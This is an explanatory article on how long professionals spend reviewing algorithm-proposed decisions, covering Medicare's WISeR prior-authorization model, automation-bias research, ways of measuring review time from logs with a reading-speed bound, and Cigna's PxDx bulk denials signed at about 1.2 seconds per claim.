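# Review time per decision when professionals sign off on algorithmic recommendations

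## Why a professional signs off on an algorithm's recommendation

In insurance, lending and medicine, software proposes decisions that a qualified person must approve before they take effect. *Sign-off* means approving a decision and becoming answerable for it. The *reviewer* is the person who signs off, such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist, lawyer or loan officer. *Review time* is the time the reviewer spends on one case between seeing it and deciding it. Computer logs often record this time, and some show only a few seconds per case.

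### One request, from clinic to letter

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has run an experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states since January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has technology companies check requests for a short list of treatments with a record of waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. This is a form of *prior authorization*, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Under *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the CMS notice that set up the experiment, the provider asks for "provisional affirmation of coverage" before the patient gets the treatment or anyone files a claim.

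Suppose a clinic in Ohio wants to implant a nerve stimulator. It submits a form with the patient's name and Medicare number, the procedure and diagnosis codes, and the relevant parts of the medical record. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says these can include recent visit notes, scans, lab results, earlier treatments and the doctor's argument for medical necessity. The company first confirms that the request falls under the scheme. Then, under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), it uses "enhanced technology" and its clinicians to compare the documents with Medicare's coverage rules. If the documents meet the rules, the clinic gets an approval valid for 120 days. If they don't, a clinician must conduct a medical review before the company sends a refusal. The company then sends the clinic a letter, with a copy to the patient, that explains in detail why it refused the request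 and how the clinic can resubmit or ask to speak with a clinician.

All of this normally takes at most three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. But the deadline runs from when the request arrives to when the company answers, so a company could meet it whether its clinician read the file for forty minutes or hardly opened it.

CMS wants approvals to be automatic "wherever possible" but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. This is partly because the companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, which gives them an incentive to refuse. The clinician's review is one check on that incentive. CMS also audits the decisions, and a company loses its payment if an appeal later overturns the refusal.

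CMS describes the clinician's role in two different ways. In its guide for the companies, the clinician "confirms" that the request fails the criteria. In its answers to the public, CMS promises that a clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation to refuse. A clinician who is confirming can start from a proposed answer and look for a reason to object to it. Making the recommendation usually takes longer, because the clinician has to start from the file.

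### What the signature should add

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine reasons why lawmakers put people into automated systems. The most obvious is that an expert catches mistakes. Their example is MIDAS, the system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44 percent were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review, but reviewers still let many false accusations through. Michigan nevertheless settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of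 fraud.

A reviewer can also know facts that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available if something goes wrong. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Software working as designed would still produce it because there is no field for the refusal, but a physician who knows the patient would see the problem at once.

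The signature also makes someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold the reviewer responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A reviewer without those becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they had no real means of changing.

The other reasons on the list include giving the affected person an explanation, respecting that person's dignity, and stopping the system in an emergency. Some reasons require almost no review time, such as protecting jobs or showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues call the second a "stand-in" role and suspect that many reviewers currently fill it. A human can also be there purely as friction, to slow the machine down. How worrying a short review time is therefore depends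 on what the signature is for. If the reviewer is there to catch errors or supply missing facts, they need enough time to find them.

Legislators who require a signature also draw on an older idea of fairness. As a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell recalls, the American Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* that whoever hears a case must be the one who decides it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces how European data protection law, and more slowly American law, turned this sort of concern into a claimed right to have a human decide instead of a machine, and criticizes the fact that no jurisdiction had defined that right precisely. Contracts pass the same demand on to vendors. The WISeR companies, for instance, work under a participation agreement with CMS, and an agency that hands its decisions to a vendor has good reason to want a licensed person there who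 answers for them.

### Batches, queues and alerts

The word "review" covers quite different physical activities, depending on how the work reaches the reviewer.

In *batch approval*, the reviewer signs many cases with one action. The screen lists the cases, perhaps with a patient number, a code and a proposed outcome on each line, and the reviewer glances down the list, selects the lines and clicks once. If anyone reads the individual files, they do so before this step or in another office. The best-known figure in this field, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim at the American insurer Cigna, comes from batch approval.

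In a *queue*, the reviewer opens one case at a time, as with the clinic in Ohio. In a full review, the clinician reads the software's recommendation, checks the notes and scans against the coverage criteria, may telephone the doctor who sent the request, and records a decision with a reason. Opening cases one at a time makes it possible to read each one, but doesn't guarantee how much the reviewer reads. Content moderators at Facebook also worked through a queue of flagged images and posts, and had a few seconds for each, according to press and academic reports from the 2010s.

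An *alert* interrupts a person who is doing something else. A doctor orders a drug, a box warns of an interaction with another drug, and the doctor either changes the order or dismisses the box. There may be only a line or two to read. The doctor was just treating this patient and already knows most of what the decision depends on, so the review consists largely of remembering. If the software fails to produce a warning, there is no review time to record. Alberdi et al. (2009) examined errors in which people using alerting systems in health care missed a problem that the software had not flagged.

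### Meaningful review and automation bias

*Meaningful review* is review by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision, and who uses them. Regulators have arrived at similar definitions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes a draft by California's privacy agency, under which the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must "review and analyze" it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The draft definition does not mention time, although a reviewer needs time to analyse a file.

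The clause "and who uses them" is there because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people do this even when other information contradicts the machine.

Much of the early work on the bias came out of aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. They kept a cursor on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

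Each student met 100 events. At six of them the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for the students who flew without one. Skitka calls these *omission errors*. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students obeyed 3.92 of the six on average. She calls these *commission errors*. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94, so blind faith doesn't explain why they obeyed it.

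The aid was still useful overall. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, reports that students without the aid did better, but in the NASA figures they did better only on events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, and those without it to about 84. A person with an aid can therefore do better overall than a person alone, yet do badly when the aid fails, and those are the cases that justify having a reviewer.

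In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style cockpit automation on trained pilots, who have a licence to lose, unlike students in a laboratory. The researchers varied how far the pilots had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. These results give little reason to expect a signature alone to make a reviewer careful. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that were never there, which is a reason to prefer a log to a reviewer's own account of what he or she looked at.

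The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Alberdi et al. argue that the usual term for the problem, "over-reliance", can mislead because managers may respond by retraining the reviewer when some of the causes lie elsewhere.

### Wagner's argument that some reviewers are only nominal

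Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology and human rights, argued that in some systems the reviewer never has a real chance to check the recommendation, whereas a biased reviewer could check it but doesn't. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), he calls a system "quasi-automation" if it is fully automatic except for a human's rubber stamp. European safeguards against fully automated decisions lapse once a human takes part, so a company has a reason to put someone at the end of the process, and that person may then carry the liability too.

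Wagner's examples include Facebook's moderators and border guards who get a list of suspicious passengers from an algorithm. He cites the EU border agency Frontex, which says a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he thinks it highly unlikely that guards get much longer to assess the algorithm's results. This inference is slightly shaky, since the 12 seconds describe ordinary passport control and nobody in his account timed the guards on flagged passengers. His stronger point is that officers seem never to ignore a flag, however much time they have.

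Wagner offers seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation. It is more likely if:

1. the person has little time for the task;
2. the person is poorly qualified for it;
3. the person bears a large share of the liability when something goes wrong;
4. the person gets little support, psychological or otherwise, for demanding work;
5. the person must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person;
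6. the person lacks access to relevant information;
7. the person lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so.

Wagner lists time first among his criteria but sets no minimum time for a review to count. Most of the criteria are matters of degree, and he does not say how to weigh them against each other. The seventh is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software could be approving recommendations without real review, or the software could almost never be wrong. The rate of disagreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

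Wagner wanted the rules for full automation to also cover quasi-automation, and British law has since moved in that direction. Under the provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended and in full force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, cites evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

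An ordinary computer log can directly measure two of Wagner's seven criteria: how long the reviewer took and how often the reviewer disagreed. It contains much less about what the reviewer already knew, or whether a nurse had read and summarized the file beforehand. Without that context, the time per case is hard to interpret. Twelve seconds may be plenty for a pharmacist to dismiss a warning she dealt with that morning for the same patient, but it is too short to review a sixty-page surgical file that nobody else has read.

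## How review time is calculated and what it can prove

Most figures for review time are calculated, and different methods can produce very different figures for the same work. An analyst may subtract a file's opening time from its closing time, divide a reviewer's total logged time by the number of cases, work backwards from a manager's productivity sheet, or time the reviewer with a stopwatch.

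### Where the seconds come from

The simplest way to calculate review time is to subtract opening time from closing time, but this includes time spent away from the file, such as a lunch break. Software vendors therefore try to count only active time, and must decide how long a user can be inactive before the clock stops. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) compared 102 studies of the logs that medical record systems keep. Epic, a large American vendor, stops the clock after five seconds without a click or keystroke. Its competitor Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who wrote their own rules chose cut-offs between 30 seconds and five minutes.

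A short inactivity cut-off excludes breaks such as lunch, but it also excludes time spent reading. If a doctor studies a surgeon's letter for three minutes without touching the mouse, a five-second cut-off records only a few seconds. A five-minute cut-off records all three minutes, but it would also record three minutes for a colleague who spent them on the phone. Seventeen of the 102 studies reported that their measures might systematically undercount time, and six reported that theirs might overcount it. Only eight reported checking a measure against another source.

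A reviewer may also work on one case over several sessions. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* gives the example of a doctor who looks at a chart from 1:00 to 1:03, sees the patient at 1:40 and finishes the notes that evening or the next day. If a reviewer reads a file on Monday, telephones the clinic and signs on Tuesday in four seconds, an analyst who looks only at the last session will report a four-second review. If two files are open at once, the same minute may count towards both. Time can also be recorded under the wrong person's name. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, clinicians whose software allowed only one open record at a time reported using a colleague's login to get around the limit.

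Dividing total logged time by the number of cases avoids some timing errors, because it doesn't matter which file each minute was logged to. But the time and the cases have to cover the same work. For this reason, *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* did not divide time by patient visits. The software counted all the time advanced practice practitioners spent in the records, but only the visits they handled without a physician, so the division would have overstated their time per visit.

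In an insurer's office, the error can go the other way. If a nurse reads the file for twenty minutes and writes a summary, and the doctor signs after ten seconds, dividing the doctor's time by the doctor's cases gives ten seconds, although the case got over twenty minutes of attention. Nurses' work is easy to miss in practice. The studies Rule and colleagues found that used vendors' ready-made measures covered only physicians and advanced practitioners. Whether the nurse's twenty minutes should count is a separate question, because the doctor relied on the summary and would probably not notice if the nurse had left something out.

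Batch approval makes the average time per case even harder to interpret. If a reviewer has a list of 80 cases on the screen for two minutes and then signs them all with one click, the average is 1.5 seconds per case, but that isn't the time spent on any particular case. The reviewer may have read the files earlier, in which case the figure measures only the signing. An employer who disputes the figure can check the log, where any earlier reading should have left separate entries.

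A productivity sheet contains less than a log, often just the number of cases each person closed in a day or a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, published in January 2003, used such counts to examine the American board that hears immigration appeals, where staff attorneys assessed the evidence and proposed a decision for a board member to approve. One member, Frederick Hess, signed more than 50 decisions on 31 October 2002, or about one every ten minutes if he worked nine hours without a break. The Justice Department objected that the date on a decision was the day the board mailed it, and that the member might have decided it earlier. This objection is fair for a one-day count, since mailing a week's decisions together would make the pace look five times as fast, but it is much weaker for a monthly or quarterly count. Board members also did not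 dispute in private that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

An observer with a stopwatch can see when a reviewer stops for lunch or a phone call. But observation is slow and expensive, and people may behave differently when watched. A reviewer under observation will probably not approve a case in two seconds, so stopwatch times may well be too long. Observers also miss events. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, they followed 101 patient visits but recorded the physician's login time for only 76, while the log supplied it for every visit. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* combined the two methods. Observers timed the doctors during the shift, and the researchers used logs to measure how much work the doctors did afterward.

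### The time ceiling and the reading minimum

Working hours and case counts are crude, but they do allow one firm calculation. The *time ceiling* is the longest average review time that the reviewer's working hours and caseload allow:

> time ceiling (seconds per case) = working hours × 3,600 ÷ number of cases

The *reading minimum* is the shortest time in which a person could read what the decision depends on:

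> reading minimum (seconds) = words needed ÷ reading speed (words per second)

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four words a second, and most read between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the typical speed, which Brysbaert thinks is too high. He traces it partly to tests with very easy texts and to one study of ten MIT students. The participants in the pooled studies were also mostly university students, so 238 is unlikely to be too low for the general population.

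Suppose an insurer's doctor works 160 hours in a month and signs 4,000 decisions. That allows an average of at most 160 × 3,600 ÷ 4,000 = 144 seconds per case. If each file contains 1,200 relevant words, reading them at four words per second takes 300 seconds. The doctor could therefore read at most 1,920 files, or 48 percent of them, which would leave no time for the other 2,080.

The same steps work for any numbers. The files that the reviewer reads in full, multiplied by the reading minimum, cannot take more time than the reviewer has. Dividing by the number of cases gives:

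> share of cases read in full ≤ time ceiling ÷ reading minimum

This is a case of Markov's inequality, and it holds however the doctor divided up the month. The assumptions also favor the doctor, because the 160 hours include meetings, phone calls and typing, and the reading minimum includes no time for thinking, looking at scans or comparing the notes with the coverage criteria.

How much the bound proves depends on the reading speed, as the same example shows:

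| Reading speed | Time for 1,200 words | Largest share of files read |
|---|---|---|
| 175 words a minute (slow end of the usual range) | 411 seconds | 35% |
| 238 (average) | 303 seconds | 48% |
| 300 (fast end of the usual range) | 240 seconds | 60% |
| 450 (an older estimate for skimming) | 160 seconds | 90% |
| 800 (laboratory limit) | 90 seconds | no limit |

The skimming estimate comes from the reading researcher Ronald Carver, whose theory of separate reading speeds Brysbaert mostly rejects. The figure of 800 words a minute is the highest that Education Progress, an education site, gives for reading at an optimized print size. The 48 percent bound falls to zero at 500 words a minute, because the doctor could then finish a file in exactly 144 seconds. That would be "very fast reading" even with easy material, according to an earlier psychologist whom Brysbaert quotes. Still, a doctor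 who claims to skim could dispute the 48 percent to some extent. Skimming can't account for an average of a second or two, because even at 800 words a minute a person gets through only 16 words in 1.2 seconds, the average reported at Cigna.

The bound on the share of *cases* assumes that every file takes at least the minimum reading time. If files vary in length and the analyst uses the average length, the reviewer can exceed the bound by reading the short ones first. Suppose half of the 4,000 files have 200 words and half have 2,200, so the average is still 1,200. The doctor can read all 2,000 short files in 100,000 seconds and 865 long ones in the time left, or 72 percent of all files. The doctor has still read at most 48 percent of the *words*.

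Estimating "words needed" also takes some judgement. A single laboratory result in a sixty-page file may determine the decision, and a reviewer who knows where to find it needs to read only that page. Counting all sixty pages overstates the minimum reading time, so the resulting figure proves very little. It is better to list the documents that the coverage rule refers to and count only the words in those.

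To calculate review time per decision, the analyst should use the most hours the reviewer could have had, including overtime. Active time from a log with a five-second cut-off is unsuitable because it may omit time spent reading, which is what the analyst is trying to rule out.

Researchers have also used this kind of comparison outside insurance. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join an invented social network whose privacy policy should have taken 29 to 32 minutes to read. Most people skipped the policy, and the rest had it open for 73 seconds on average. By the bound above, at most about 4 percent of those who opened it could have read it all.

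### Why an average isn't enough

A time ceiling is an average and may not describe any individual case. For example, a reviewer who spends one second on 90 percent of cases and 120 seconds on the other 10 percent has a mean of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 120 = 12.9 seconds, the same as a colleague who spends 12.9 seconds on every case. If each file has 120 words and takes 30 seconds to read, the colleague has read none of them in full, while the first reviewer may have read a tenth. Calculated from the mean, the upper bound on the share of files read in full is 12.9 ÷ 30 = 43 percent for both. That bound is correct, but anyone who has the individual times can find a much tighter one by counting the cases that took less than 30 seconds.

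The median here is one second, which describes the typical case well. It barely changes if someone forgets to close a file, whereas one file left open for an hour adds 36 seconds to the mean of a hundred cases. Even without such errors, the mean will usually be higher than the median because a few cases take much longer to read than the rest. But the median alone would not show that a tenth of cases got two minutes. A company that wants outsiders to judge its reviews should publish the whole distribution, or at least several percentiles and the share of cases below the reading minimum.

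It should also split the times by outcome. If the one-second cases in the example are approvals and the two-minute cases are refusals, the reviewer quickly approved what patients wanted and spent more time on the decisions that could hurt them. This is close to what CMS wants in WISeR, where approvals can be automatic. If the one-second cases are refusals, the mean and median are the same, but nine in ten patients were refused coverage after one second. Which outcome needs more time depends on the field. A doctor who quickly approves a dangerous drug order, for example, can do more harm than one who quickly cancels it.

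Splitting review times by whether the reviewer agreed with the software is useful for the same reason, but the results are easier to misread. Reviewers who disagree often have to type an explanation, which may account for most of the extra time. Their longer times therefore don't show that they read those files more closely than the ones where they agreed.

### What short and long times can show

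A very short review time can rule out reading because eyes have physical limits. In a rough calculation that Brysbaert repeats, a reader takes in seven or eight letters each time the eyes stop, and they stop four or five times a second. A long time cannot prove that a review was good, because a person can leave a file open without reading it. A ten-minute review may consist of two minutes of work and a phone call. Even somebody who looks at the right page the whole time may accept a wrong recommendation, as the students in Skitka's experiment did with the correct gauges in front of them.

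A short review time can rule out only that the reviewer read that particular text during the recorded interval. The reviewer may have read it the day before or already know the patient. Some tasks involve hardly any text, and a trained reviewer can recognize certain things in an image at a glance. Speed can also be a sign of competence. Zhang and Conrad (2014) point out in *Speeding in Web Surveys* that in psychological experiments, faster answers usually go with simpler mental processes and fewer errors.

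Zhang and Conrad studied extremely fast answers among 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel. They flagged every answer given in less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question. The average person answered 15 of 54 questions this fast. The survey also had eight grids, where people rate a list of statements on the same scale. Those who persistently answered too fast gave every statement the same rating on about two grids, compared with one for everyone else. This is decent evidence that answering faster than one can read tends to go with carelessness, although some people may have held the same view of every statement. The threshold is also a bit strict. It equals 200 words a minute, which is slower than Brysbaert's average, so it will catch some ordinary readers. The researchers used it to find people who were often fast and did not claim that it could be used to judge a single answer.

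In *Marwan Youssef Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003), the First Circuit, a US appeals court, considered what a reviewer's daily total could prove about a single case. The immigration board member who rejected the appeal of Albathani, a Lebanese asylum seeker, had signed over 50 decisions that day. The court accepted that the record of his hearing "could not be reviewed in ten minutes", but it refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that the board was skipping the review its regulations required. It added that evidence of systematic violations would have made this "a different case".

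The refusal is partly right as arithmetic, though it sounds odd next to the remark about ten minutes, because ten minutes was an average. The caseloads of Hess and his colleagues ranged from complex asylum claims to simple questions of jurisdiction, and a member could have spent two hours on Albathani and a few minutes on each of the others. The ceiling can show that a reviewer didn't read everything, but showing that a particular file went unread requires the time spent on that file. The board's critics had only a count, and the Justice Department said it was not tracking how many cases each member reviewed.

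### When a simple rule decides the case

A company can defend short review times by saying that its cases don't require reading the file. Suppose a health plan pays for one routine eye test a year, and the software finds a second claim from the same patient four months after the first. The doctor could spend an hour on the patient's file without learning anything that changes the decision, so a two-second sign-off is no worse than a long review.

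This defence works only if the rule settles the case, with no exceptions or need for judgment, and the inputs are reliable. "One test a year" can be such a rule, but deciding whether a test is "medically necessary" takes judgment. If the plan makes an exception for people with diabetes, somebody has to check whether the patient has diabetes. If a clerk has typed the wrong date or code, or put the first test on the wrong patient's record, the rule will produce a wrong refusal every time, and the doctor can discover this only by looking at something other than the software's output.

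The immigration board had a version of this rule for simple cases. One member could uphold a decision without giving reasons if precedent squarely controlled the issue or if the questions on appeal were too insubstantial for a three-member panel. But the member first had to determine that the result was correct and that any errors were harmless, which seems to require reading the record. Deciding that a case is simple may therefore take as long as the review it is meant to save.

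The Los Angeles Times describes a case that looked as simple as the eye test. An immigration judge had ordered the deportation of Prakong Phunta Thanthima, a seamstress from Thailand, because she missed a court date. The court had sent the notice to a sweatshop where she had once worked, which had already closed, even though the immigration service had her correct address. Hess rejected her appeal in two paragraphs because she should have given the court her address as well. Her lawyer suspected that nobody had read the record, but the two paragraphs don't prove that, since Hess did deal with the address. The case shows that an input as simple as "did not appear" can omit important facts.

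Where both conditions hold, the signature adds almost nothing to the accuracy of each decision. It can still make somebody answerable for the rule and the data it uses. A doctor could do that job properly by studying the rule once, checking it against the policy, and reading a random sample of files in full to see how often the inputs are wrong. That might take a few days a year and would probably catch more mistakes than clicking to approve 4,000 cases a month. The company would then have to tell patients that a doctor had approved the rule, and could no longer claim that one had reviewed their case.

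## Bulk denials at Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a simple rule to deny payment for cheap tests and treatments, and has had its doctors sign the denials. It calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker and co-authors, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

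### From mismatch to denial letter

Cigna uses PxDx after the patient has had the test and the clinic has billed for it. The bill includes a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. Software checks the two codes against Cigna's list of the diagnoses it accepts as a reason for each procedure. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, one of the company's staff doctors.

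The medical director then denies a batch of claims with one electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Each patient gets a letter under the doctor's name saying the treatment was not "medically necessary".

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who led the design of PxDx more than a decade ago, told ProPublica why Cigna wanted it. In an ordinary review, a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director examines it. Former executives said a denial processed this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. PxDx made denials cheap too, because the doctor no longer had to open the file. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. UnitedHealthcare did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it uses such a system.

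In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the patient's file. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but added the test anyway.

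The saving works out at roughly $135 per denial, less than the few hundred dollars an ordinary review could cost. If the former executives' estimate is right, Cigna could save money on this test only if its doctors skipped the ordinary review. The short review time was therefore part of the design, and telling the doctors to be more careful would have defeated the purpose of PxDx.

### What the spreadsheet proves

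An internal spreadsheet that the reporters saw lists Cigna's medical directors by name, with the number of cases each handled in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said these were denials. One medical director had 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, a second had more than 80,000, and a third had more than 63,000 in two months early that year. If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, as seems likely, these three directors signed most of the denials.

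The average of 1.2 seconds is harder to assess because ProPublica attributes it to company documents but doesn't explain how Cigna measured it. In batch approval, the average may reflect little more than the time spent clicking. It is also higher than the former doctor's estimate of 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Both could be right if the doctors usually spent some time looking over the list before they clicked. Cigna probably had real timing data, because *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that it also timed its doctors on cases they opened one by one.

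If the average is correct, the 300,000 denials took a total of 300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, which is two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. The medical director with 121,000 denials would have spent about 40 hours on them, or one working week out of eight.

The denial counts alone are enough to calculate the maximum time available per claim, so the case against PxDx doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. The table shows this maximum for two schedules, two months of full-time work (320 hours) and twelve-hour days on all 59 days of January and February (708 hours).

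| Denials in two months | Ceiling at 320 hours | Ceiling at 708 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 80,000 | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 63,000 | 18 seconds | 40 seconds |

The first doctor could therefore have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim during normal working hours, even with no other work. An average reader reads about 38 words in that time. If each patient's file had 1,200 relevant words, the doctor could have read at most 3 percent of the files in full.

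Cigna's timing could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly eight without changing the conclusion. An error in the counts would matter more, for example if the column included claims that Cigna had paid. But for a doctor to have spent five minutes on each claim, the spreadsheet would have to overstate the real number more than thirtyfold, because a doctor can review only 3,840 claims at that pace in 320 hours. Cigna did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

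The ceiling doesn't rule out an earlier reading by a nurse, but Muney told ProPublica, "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse." He had no obvious reason to make the system sound worse than it was, since he also defended it and was certain it had saved billions of dollars.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that claims with the right diagnosis codes go through automatically. On its website, Cigna adds that the tests and treatments are common and relatively cheap, and that anyone can look up the coverage policies. If a claim fails, the clinic can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, or it can appeal. The review takes place after the treatment, so it doesn't prevent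 any patient from getting care. Cigna uses PxDx for only "a small subset of services", according to a company statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

Cigna's lawyers later gave a fuller account of what the doctors do in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit summarized their positions. The lawyers said the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approved the denial if they agreed with it. They said the directors could do this efficiently because Cigna had already put the scientific evidence into the policies. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure "inaccurate" but did not offer another one.

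This last argument is Cigna's best. A doctor who already knows the policy on a blood test doesn't need to reread it for every patient. Comparing two codes might well take less than 9.5 seconds, so under this account everything in the spreadsheet is possible.

A doctor who compares the codes after the software has done so might notice a mistake in the list or a bug in the program, but not a wrong code or a patient who is an exception to the policy. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. Cigna accepts that the deciding facts are sometimes missing when the doctor signs, since its lawyers wrote that its medical directors "can and would overturn" a denial on appeal if they received information that established medical necessity.

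The option to resubmit has a similar weakness. Resubmitting helps if the clinic made a typing error, and it may well fix many denials within days. But the option also means that Cigna expects some codes to be wrong, so a mismatch alone isn't enough to decide a claim. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, also reject wrongly coded claims automatically, but ProPublica notes that they don't do this on medical grounds. Cigna does deny claims on medical grounds, and in its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, though it denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

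Automatic approval may benefit clinics, but it doesn't address complaints about the denials. It also wasn't new for the nerve test, since Cigna had paid every claim for the test without review before adding it to the list. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same point about the system in general: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

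A wrong denial in PxDx does less harm than a wrong refusal of prior authorization, because the patient has already been treated. It costs somebody money, but a wrong refusal of prior authorization can prevent a patient from having an operation. Cigna's lawyers say that most of its contracts with in-network clinics protect patients from being billed for the unpaid amount, so the clinic bears the loss. These are good reasons to think PxDx does less harm, but they are irrelevant to whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

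### Denials that patients appeal

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test in the autumn of 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary, in a letter that carried the signature of the medical director with the 121,000 denials.

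Van Terheyden appealed. In April 2022 a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. He then asked for an external review, as his plan allowed. In late June a doctor from MCMC, a company that provides independent medical reviews, went through his medical record and found the test "medically necessary and appropriate", and Cigna paid for it.

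ProPublica chose this claim because it makes a good story, so it isn't evidence of how often PxDx gets things wrong. It also doesn't clearly show harm from a short review time. The second Cigna doctor wrote about van Terheyden's records, so presumably had looked at them, but reached the same answer as the first. If Cigna's policy did require an earlier diagnosis, more time for the first doctor might have changed nothing. The reviewer who helped van Terheyden had the record and did not work for Cigna.

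In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Howrigon thought this made bulk denials attractive, because many patients will grumble about a bill of a few hundred dollars and then pay it.

In May 2023 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. Its Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, compared the system with Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays for. ProPublica reported that members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and that about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were reversed, a share called the *overturn rate*. In a passage quoted in the Becker's article *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*, Rodgers wrote that if the figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's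 other plans, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover.

That condition is doubtful, because patients have more reason to fight for a treatment they haven't had yet than over a bill for one they have. People who appeal also tend to have better cases than people who don't, so we can't assume that 80 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong. An appeal often brings new information, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer misread the original information.

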